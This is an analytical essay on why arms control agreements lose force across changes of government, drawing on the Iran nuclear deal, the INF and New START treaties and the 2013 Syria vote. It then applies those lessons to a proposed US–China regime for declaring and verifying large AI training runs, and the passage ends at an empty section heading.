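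The deal was also weak in American law. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) describes it as an unsigned document that both the Obama and Trump administrations treated as a nonbinding political commitment. Some European officials argued that the UN Security Council made the deal binding by endorsing it in Resolution 2231. But the resolution only "calls upon" states to support the deal, and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase creates an obligation.

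Obama had avoided a Senate vote on a treaty, which he would have lost. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, and 42 Democrats blocked it. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

### The American exit and what followed

President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Inspectors had reported Iranian compliance since January 2016, and a senior State Department official had said in March that Iran was complying. Trump withdrew anyway because his main complaints were about things the deal allowed. It did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and its main nuclear limits would eventually expire. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing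 the Iran Nuclear Agreement* notes that the administration could have used the deal's dispute procedure but chose not to. An accusation of cheating would have been open to question without the inspectors' support.

Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said his country would stay in the deal as long as it received the economic benefits. But the restored American sanctions also threatened non-American companies that traded with Iran, so the other governments in the deal could not deliver those benefits alone. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026).

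President Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the nuclear deal with Iran. *Iranian Public Opinion At the Start of the Raisi Administration* (2021), from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, reports that Iran wanted reliable assurances that the United States would not leave again before October 2025. Biden could make promises about his own conduct, but he could not bind his successor, and the talks failed.

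By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and the inspectors left. In September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian officials had long said that Khamenei had issued a religious edict against weapons of mass destruction. After his death, foreign governments had to ask whether that promise still held. According to JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said only that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now".

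A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June, which repeated some of the old deal's weaknesses. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would again waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Iran also promised to maintain the nuclear "status quo" during the talks. Dolzikova points out in *The Nuclear Question* that this promise is hard to assess when nobody knows exactly what the status quo is. The two sides also disagreed about what they had discussed. Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would readmit inspectors, but an Iranian spokesman quoted in Outlook India's *First Breakthrough?* said the talks had not gone into nuclear details.

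Araghchi said in the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* that fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and asked what use an agreement would be if somebody broke it two months later. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* adds that inspectors had recently visited only one site, the Bushehr power station.

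In early December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, though IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Qatar was still passing messages. On 5 December Araghchi said talks could resume if Washington was serious, according to the National Herald's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if US shows seriousness*.

### What distrust at home contributed

Americans' general distrust of Washington explains little of the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, since trust was already low when Obama made the deal and was still low when Trump left it. Party mattered more. The Pew Research Center found in September 2015 that 64% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans were confident that the United States and international agencies could monitor Iran. Both groups were judging the same inspectors and instruments, so much of the gap probably reflected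 their views of Obama.

American public opinion on the deal was unsettled. Pew Research Center's *September 3-7 2015 Weekly Survey* (2015) found 21% in favour, 49% against and 30% with no opinion. The Jewish Journal (2015) compared this with a *Washington Post*–ABC poll from the same week, which found 51% in favour and only 8% undecided. Public opinion did not force Trump to withdraw. In a CNN poll shortly before the withdrawal, 63% of Americans thought the country should stay in the deal.

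Trump lost little public support by breaking Obama's promise, because he hadn't made it himself. A successor who campaigned against a promise may lose more support by keeping it than by breaking it, so a public promise protects a rival state much less after an election than before one.

In Iran, approval of the deal fell from 76% in 2015 to 48% in 2021 as the promised economic benefits failed to arrive, according to The Iran Primer's *Poll*. Nearly two-thirds of Iranians in the 2021 survey thought the United States was unlikely to keep its obligations even if it rejoined the deal, Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported. Respondents had little reason to hide their disappointment with a deal that a foreign government had abandoned. Falling support made it easier for Iran's leaders to break the limits and harder to offer new concessions.

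The return of American sanctions is still a better explanation of Iran's first breaches, which began 14 months after Trump's announcement, but it does not explain everything that followed. Britain's government told Parliament that it had restored UN sanctions because Iran's nuclear expansion had no credible civilian justification (UK Parliament, *Iran Sanctions*, 2025). Iran could have protested without enriching to 60%. Its leaders probably wanted a bargaining chip, the option of a bomb, or both.

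Perkovich argues in *No Losers*, an essay on the decline of arms control, that Iran came much closer to a nuclear weapon than it would have under the deal. Critics reply that the deal only postponed the danger. Some limits were indeed temporary, but those on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until January 2031.

### What makes a promise outlast its makers

The Iran deal's 15-year limits spanned four American presidential elections. If each election had a 30% chance of producing a president who would abandon the deal, the United States would have had about a 24% chance of keeping its side throughout. Better arrangements that cut the risk at each election to 5% would have raised that chance to about 81%. These risks are invented, but they illustrate why Iran cared so much about a guarantee that Biden could not give.

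| Arrangement | What a new leader must do to end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Announce a decision | The Iran deal, 2018 |
| Treaty with a withdrawal clause | Give notice and wait | The missile treaty, six months, 2019 |
| Treaty with an end date | Nothing | New START, 2026 |
| Domestic law | Persuade the legislature or defy it | A 2023 law on leaving NATO |
| Physical dismantling | Rebuild | The core of the Arak reactor |

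A treaty is harder to make than a political commitment, but an American president can leave either. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* notes that the Constitution explains how to make treaties but does not mention ending them. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, even though the Senate had approved it almost unanimously in 1972. Trump left two more treaties in his first term. A notice period gives the other side time to prepare or negotiate, but it protects them only if it is longer than the time the departing country needs to build what the treaty prohibits.

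Congress can make it harder for a president to leave an agreement. In 2023 it passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Nobody has tested the law in court, and a president might argue that it is unconstitutional. Congress could attach a similar condition when it approves an arms control agreement, and it could also put the promised benefits into law. Iran would have had a stronger guarantee if ending sanctions relief had required a vote in Congress. When Trump refused to certify the nuclear deal in October 2017, Congress gained a fast way to restore the sanctions, but its Republican majority did not use it.

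Support from both parties makes a successor less likely to want to leave the agreement. The United States kept destroying its chemical weapons for more than three decades, under presidents of both parties, because few people in either party had anything to gain by stopping.

Physical dismantling still protects a rival when politics changes, but how long it does so depends on what the state dismantles. Iran could take centrifuges back out of storage, and its engineers still knew how to build better ones. Rebuilding a disabled reactor core takes longer. Dismantling also puts the state that goes first at risk, because the other can accept the concession and then leave the agreement. A fairer exchange with Iran might have matched each irreversible step with money or goods that Washington could not take back, instead of a sanctions waiver.

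New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country withdrawing. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and President Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when New START expired he asked for a new and better treaty instead.

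Distrust at home played at most a small part in New START's expiry. The war in Ukraine had wrecked relations between the United States and Russia, and many American officials did not want limits that left out China's growing arsenal. The end date still mattered because it put the burden of acting on the treaty's supporters. Opponents have to act to end an open-ended agreement, but New START's supporters needed a new agreement to keep limits in place, and a new treaty would again have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

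Trump has drawn a similar conclusion about Iran. According to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), he told Fox News in November 2026 that he wanted a deal with no end date in case a later president was incompetent. Without an end date, Iran could not wait for the limits to expire, but a later American president could still withdraw from the deal, as Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018.

### After a violation comes to light

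Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US arms control agency, asked in a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after inspectors caught a state cheating. He thought governments had worked hard on detecting violations but neglected this question. A state tempted to cheat fears detection only because of what others might do in response, and it may expect them to do very little.

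Iklé thought domestic politics was one reason a government might not respond to cheating. A government that responds may have to ask its citizens to pay for new weapons or risk a war, and to admit that its treaty has failed. Meanwhile, the violator will deny everything, call the breach trivial or accuse the other side of breaking the agreement first. Voters who want to avoid the expense can choose to believe the violator.

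Britain knew in the early 1930s that Germany was rearming in breach of the Versailles treaty. In 1936 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that nothing would have made him more certain to lose an earlier election than asking voters to support British rearmament. His difficulty was the public's horror of war more than distrust of the government, but distrust weakens deterrence in the same way, by making it harder for a government to win support for responding to a breach.

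In the earlier hypothetical example, the watching state had to discover about 29% of violations to deter cheating, assuming it always responded. If it responds to only half of the violations it discovers, it has to discover about 58%. If it responds to fewer than 29%, even discovering every violation will not deter cheating. A government can therefore waste a great deal of money on satellites and inspectors if its citizens or legislators will not let it act on the findings.

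The negotiators of the Iran deal tried to solve this problem with a mechanism called snapback. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Restoring the sanctions therefore didn't require a majority. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not protect Iran.

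Snapback has a mixed record. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but most Security Council members said the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in 2025, when only four countries voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. By then Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years, and China and Russia refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. Even an automatic response needs a government with the standing to start it and others willing to carry it out.

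### The dispute over Russia's missile

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile that could fly more than 500 km, which the 1987 missile treaty banned. Russia denied it and asked for details, which American officials were reluctant to publish because doing so might reveal how they had obtained the information. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia then admitted the missile existed but said it could fly no more than 480 km.

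A missile's range isn't visible from outside. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, finally explained the American case against Russia's 9M729 missile. He said Russia had first tested it to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or submarines. Russia had then tested the same missile to less than 500 km from a mobile ground launcher. Either test could look lawful, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile of forbidden range.

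In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and launcher. The United States and most of its allies did not attend, because no one could tell from a parked launcher how far the missile flew. Inspectors might have helped earlier, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

By contrast, when American satellites found the Soviet Union's illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, anyone who looked at the pictures could see a huge building where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow at first gave an innocent explanation, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Better relations under Gorbachev had much to do with this, but the evidence was also very hard to dispute.

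In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, Washington's main difficulty was persuading other governments without exposing its sources. There is little sign that distrust among Americans delayed the response. Congress wanted a tougher response and in 2017 authorised research on an American missile of the same kind. Allies moved more slowly. In November 2018 the Dutch government told its parliament that its own intelligence confirmed the violation, and a week later NATO's foreign ministers jointly accused Russia of breaking the treaty. The Dutch statement gave voters there who doubted Washington a second source, although they could not inspect the Dutch intelligence either.

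The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended on 2 August. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, blames the Russian violation for the exit and complains that Washington had long been slow to confront Moscow over its breaches. He thinks such agreements fail because Russia and China want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Perkovich puts more weight on the military balance and suggests Russia may have decided the treaty no longer suited it. He adds that cheating is also less risky for a state without free media or competing parties.

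The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it. American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had many missiles of the type it banned. Both explanations fit the evidence better than domestic distrust does. Withdrawal was a poor punishment for Russia, since it ended Russia's obligations as well as America's and left Russia with the prohibited missile.

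### The vote on Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and the prime minister, David Cameron, published a short summary of the committee's reasons. He wanted Parliament to support a military response in principle. Under his motion, British forces would not join any attack until UN inspectors had reported and Parliament had voted again.

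On 29 August 2013, the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against the government's motion on military action in response to a chemical attack in Syria. David Cameron told members that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. In 2003, Tony Blair had asked the Commons to support a war over weapons that Iraq did not have. The vote on Syria is a clear case of a government's past claims weakening its response to a real violation.

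Many members accepted that the Syrian government had used sarin but doubted that bombing would help or feared a long war. Iraq had discredited both intelligence reports and confident predictions about military action. Better evidence would probably have won some votes, and the margin was only 13, but that evidence would not have answered the objection that an attack might make things worse.

Two days later President Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve American strikes. Approval looked unlikely, but before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

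Some people think Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons because an American attack was still possible. Others think it agreed because its Russian ally wanted to prevent one. Both could be true. The deal removed far more of the weapons than the proposed air strikes could have destroyed, so the American government's failure to win a vote at home did not rule out a useful result.

Syria did not fully honour the agreement. Its forces dropped chlorine on opposition areas, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that November. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and its new team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In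 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

This time distrust at home did not prevent a military response. Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, without asking Congress, when fewer than a quarter of Americans trusted Washington. In April 2018 Britain joined the United States and France in further strikes, and Prime Minister Theresa May did not hold a vote first. Leaders can evidently act despite public doubt when the action is quick and needs no one's consent. They have much more trouble sustaining sanctions, a large military build-up or a war.

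### Making an accusation believable

A government whose accusations are doubted at home deters cheating less, because a rival can expect a long argument before it faces any response. The government can shorten that argument by deciding, before it signs, what evidence it would publish and who else would judge that evidence. If the only proof would come from a source it could never reveal, it should look for a different limit, such as one on something that commercial satellites can photograph. It can also share its intelligence early with several governments that can check it independently. The United States did share its intelligence this way over Russia's 9M729 missile, though not at first.

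An international body that can say who broke the rules is more useful than one that can only report what happened. The UN inspectors in Damascus in 2013 could confirm that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who used it, which left the most disputed question to national intelligence agencies. A later OPCW team could name those responsible. Russia and Syria rejected its findings, but sceptical British and American voters no longer had to rely on their own leaders' word.

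Outside judges cannot make governments willing to act on their findings. When the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for breaking its obligations, the Council's members were still arguing about whether the old UN resolutions applied.

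## Applying the steps to a US–Chinese agreement on large AI training runs

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to talk about AI, but neither promised anything the other could check. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), added that AI "must be kept under human control". These arrangements are voluntary and include no verification or enforcement. They are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to arms control.

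Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The more specific promise is therefore known only from Bessent's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

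Inspectors could in principle check a promise to limit AI in weapons. CSET's *AI Verification* describes inspections of "verification zones", the parts of a weapon system that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force. But a government would have to let a rival examine its weapons, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to face severe political obstacles. Large training runs are an easier place to start. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the biggest runs need thousands of specialised chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify.

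### The reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an agreement that is a good test of these steps. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations and allow it to be monitored. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site when it found a discrepancy.

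Under this agreement, each country could train models as large as it liked but could not keep its biggest runs secret. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on size, but says it would still reduce the risk of surprise.

### What the leader and the laggard could gain

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Trump puts the lead at a year or more. After the September summit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

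The leader is therefore mainly tempted to stay out of the agreement. Daley thinks the leader's choice depends on how long a lead lasts. If a few months' advantage could turn into a permanent monopoly, a leader that declared its runs would warn its rival and get nothing in return. If leads are temporary, declarations also benefit the leader, because it learns when the laggard is about to catch up, and both countries avoid the expense of emergency programmes based on rumour.

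China could gain more from a hidden run, which might let it catch up before the United States noticed, but it has fewer chips to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that China has about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A secret site with 100,000 chips would use about 9% of China's stock, and Chinese companies would notice the loss, but a site with 10,000 would use less than 1%. Smuggled chips would not appear in the estimate.

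The earlier model of cheating assumes that success exposes the cheater, because a state that has secretly built a bomb usually wants its rival to know. A state with a secret AI model may prefer to use it quietly, to break into networks or speed up its research. In the earlier invented example, success contributed 10 percentage points of the 29% chance of exposure. If the state kept its AI model secret, monitoring would have to provide the full 29%.

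The leader's and laggard's interests would conflict more under an agreement that slowed AI down. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This objection applies less to Daley's agreement, which leaves the race as it is, although the laggard would still learn something about the leader's AI development.

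### Whose distrust matters

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China about whom people trust to govern AI. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

Li's finding is consistent with Americans' low trust in Washington because it is a ranking, and people can trust their own government very little and everyone else even less. The Chinese answers may also overstate trust, since people may be reluctant to admit distrust when asked directly, which is why researchers use list experiments.

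The ranking is still useful to negotiators. Citizens of each country would probably doubt findings by the other's inspectors, so a secretariat might do better to include experts from elsewhere. Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival. Talking about shared benefits might narrow the gap, as Li suggests, but the surveys do not show that changing people's view of AI would change whom they trust.

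Companies matter more to this agreement than voters do because they own most of the chips and keep the records. A developer may also want limits that its government will not accept, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and weapons that kill without a human in ultimate control.

China could draw little reassurance from Anthropic's refusal, because a company's conditions cover only its own models and the government can look for another supplier. The quarrel did show foreigners that at least one American developer would publicly refuse its own government, and so might object to helping with a secret violation. But Anthropic is not neutral between the two countries. Its *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development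 and continued limits on chip sales to China, the state-run Global Times described his plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

The dispute was also about how the military uses a model, which a declaration of its training would not reveal. The November understanding comes closer to addressing military use but falls short of what Anthropic wanted. If a human only has to be involved in launching an operation, weapons could still choose their own targets after the launch.

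Beijing may doubt that Washington can control its companies at all. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could start only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own AI companies. The demand was partly a bargaining position, but it was also reasonable, because an American promise to declare training runs is worth little if an American company can ignore it.

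The companies may be more willing to cooperate than the Pentagon dispute suggests. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But it is easier for companies to ask for research than to admit foreign monitors.

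### How long a hidden run would take

Suppose the two countries set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

Researchers often count computing power in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 10,000 of these chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. They would reach the threshold in 289 days.

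| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Daley points out that a system that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Suppose the secretariat needs 60 days to confirm a suspicion, and the governments need another 60 to settle on a response and stop the run. Monitors would then have to find the 10,000-chip site within 169 days of the run's start. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time would be about 44%.

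With 100,000 chips, the run would finish in 29 days, so even discovery on the first day would come too late. The watching country would have to notice the site during construction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months. At that speed, the watching country would need its first clue within about a month after construction began. A country that put the chips in an existing building might give even less notice.

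### What outsiders can see

The 10,000-chip site is at the edge of what satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that it would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 MW and missed all those below, though the sample included only four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

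Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would find it difficult to conceal a site with 100,000 chips, but that outsiders could not completely rule out a hidden one. Electricity records would help only if the inspected country shared them, and a steady demand of 10 MW could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The largest AI sites are closer to missile silos in how easy they are to distinguish, while the smallest are closer to fermenters.

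Counting chips may work better than looking for buildings. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their essential components, so monitors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Researchers have linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million without a known owner, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

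Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give another reason to track the chips. Developers are learning to spread a single training run over distant sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a 100,000-chip run is split among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and no site draws more than about 5 MW. Splitting the work makes the run 30% longer, about 38 days instead of 29, which they suggest a government determined to cheat could easily accept.

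### The monitoring proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. Three use equipment inside the chips or attached to them, and the other three, whistle-blowing, interviews and espionage, rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, a state could probably get around the equipment, while the methods that rely on people need little preparation.

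| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Inspectors count chips and install cameras to make sure they stay where they are | Could start at once, if countries allowed access | Chips that nobody declares |
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | Two to five years for new chips, in Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate | Both countries must trust the chip's design and manufacture |
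| Devices beside chips | Taps record data passing between chips, and sensors measure power use | One to three years for a version added to existing chips, in the same estimate | Little testing against a determined state |
| Trusted data centre | Staff repeat parts of a declared run and compare the results | Possibly years of joint work | Both countries must trust its hardware |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

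Inspection of data centres is possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers checks on where exported chips are, who is using them and whether the use is forbidden, which governments could add within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for American export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

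For a declared run, inspectors would first count the chips. The company would declare what it planned to compute, and taps would record the traffic between chips during the run. A trusted data centre would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the work to check whether they produced the recorded results. Finally, the secretariat would add up how much of each chip's time it could account for.

Small gaps in that total matter. If a country declared a million H100s and monitors could not account for 1% of their time, the unexplained computation would equal the output of 10,000 chips. That is as much as the hidden site in the example could produce, and the country would not need to hide a building to get it.

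Most of this equipment is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust, but offers only a schematic design. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. These experiments are useful, but monitoring one rack is much easier than monitoring a site with 100,000 chips owned by a hostile state.

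Monitoring declared runs could also expose some secret research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a country that develops forbidden methods on a small hidden cluster, then needs its big, monitored data centres to train a model using those methods. Inspectors who reviewed the code and data for large runs might recognise the methods, but the review would also show them some of a company's most valuable secrets. Daley's agreement would not need such a review because it doesn't restrict research.

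Whistle-blowers could report hidden sites that satellites miss, but small sites have fewer employees who might come forward. A period without reports would also be better evidence of compliance by the United States than by China, where speaking out is more dangerous.

In November 2026 Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on these problems, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026). They discuss how to turn broad aims into specific claims that another country can check. They group verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussion with governments and companies. They also call for research on equipment that both countries could trust. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it is valuable because people from both countries have agreed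 on a description of the problem, which official negotiators have not yet done in public.

### What monitoring would give away

The data centre that trains a commercial model may also serve intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its research. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

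Daley's answer is "filterability". The monitoring equipment should reveal only whether the inspected country is complying, and that country should be able to check what information left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that filterability can work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Without it, each side may restrict the data it provides, so its rival becomes less certain and demands more access.

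Countries can reduce the problem by choosing carefully where to put their chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, since inspectors could then visit without seeing anything else of military value. Both governments would have to do this in advance.

The monitored companies and their customers may worry about their own government as much as the foreign one. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose private information and concentrate power, and they propose limiting it to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. This limit would also help the US government politically, because many Americans already expect it to misuse AI surveillance and would have more reason to oppose an agreement that let officials monitor ordinary people's computers.

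### Whether anyone can verify it

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, does not believe the United States could check Chinese promises about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September, contrasting AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. He also said that China had already refused to slow its development of the most advanced AI.

He has a strong case against relying on today's technology for a ban or a long pause. The United States could not be confident of finding every hidden site with 10,000 chips, and under a ban, missing even one might matter a great deal. Amodo, which makes the equipment and so has a stake in the answer, replies that verification is possible and that work on it has begun.

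Scher and Thiergart have a better reply. They admit that most of the methods they studied need years of development, but argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. If each country's inspectors could visit the other's data centres and count the chips, both governments would know much more than they do now. Verification therefore depends partly on the political choice of how much access to allow.

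Detection can also deter cheating without being certain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography, meaning one that cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. Such a state will hold back if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the damage it would suffer if caught, is high enough. In Gan's example of a pause, a 32% chance was enough. The 44% chance in the hidden-run example might therefore deter a cautious government, though not one that expected a decisive advantage.

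Sacks's objection is weakest against an agreement like Daley's, because a country that missed a hidden run would lose some warning but would not have stopped its own work in the meantime. The two governments could also start with tests instead of promises. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent has already said that he expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

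### Getting it approved

Trump would be well placed to win Senate approval if he wanted an agreement. Senators who worry about China might accept his judgement more readily than a Democrat's, as earlier senators accepted Nixon's and Bush's. But he has shown little wish to accept limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, while the United States was slow to issue a matching statement.

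A later Democratic president might be keener on an agreement but would probably have to offer sceptical senators something in return for their support. If they were offered more money for military AI, China might reasonably doubt that it had gained anything from the agreement.

Daley's scheme needs national laws that require companies to keep records and admit monitors, so an executive agreement would not be enough. Congress would probably have to pass legislation even if the Senate never voted on a treaty. Legislation would make the agreement slower to approve but harder for a new president to abandon. Passing it would also publicly answer Beijing's question about whether American rules apply to American companies.

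Daley expects some opponents of the agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it, as opponents of a nuclear test ban once did with the possibility of muffling explosions in underground caverns. He recommends that experts from both countries test the equipment together before either government takes a firm position. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work in the nuclear case, but AI negotiators would have much less time.

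### Keeping up with more efficient training

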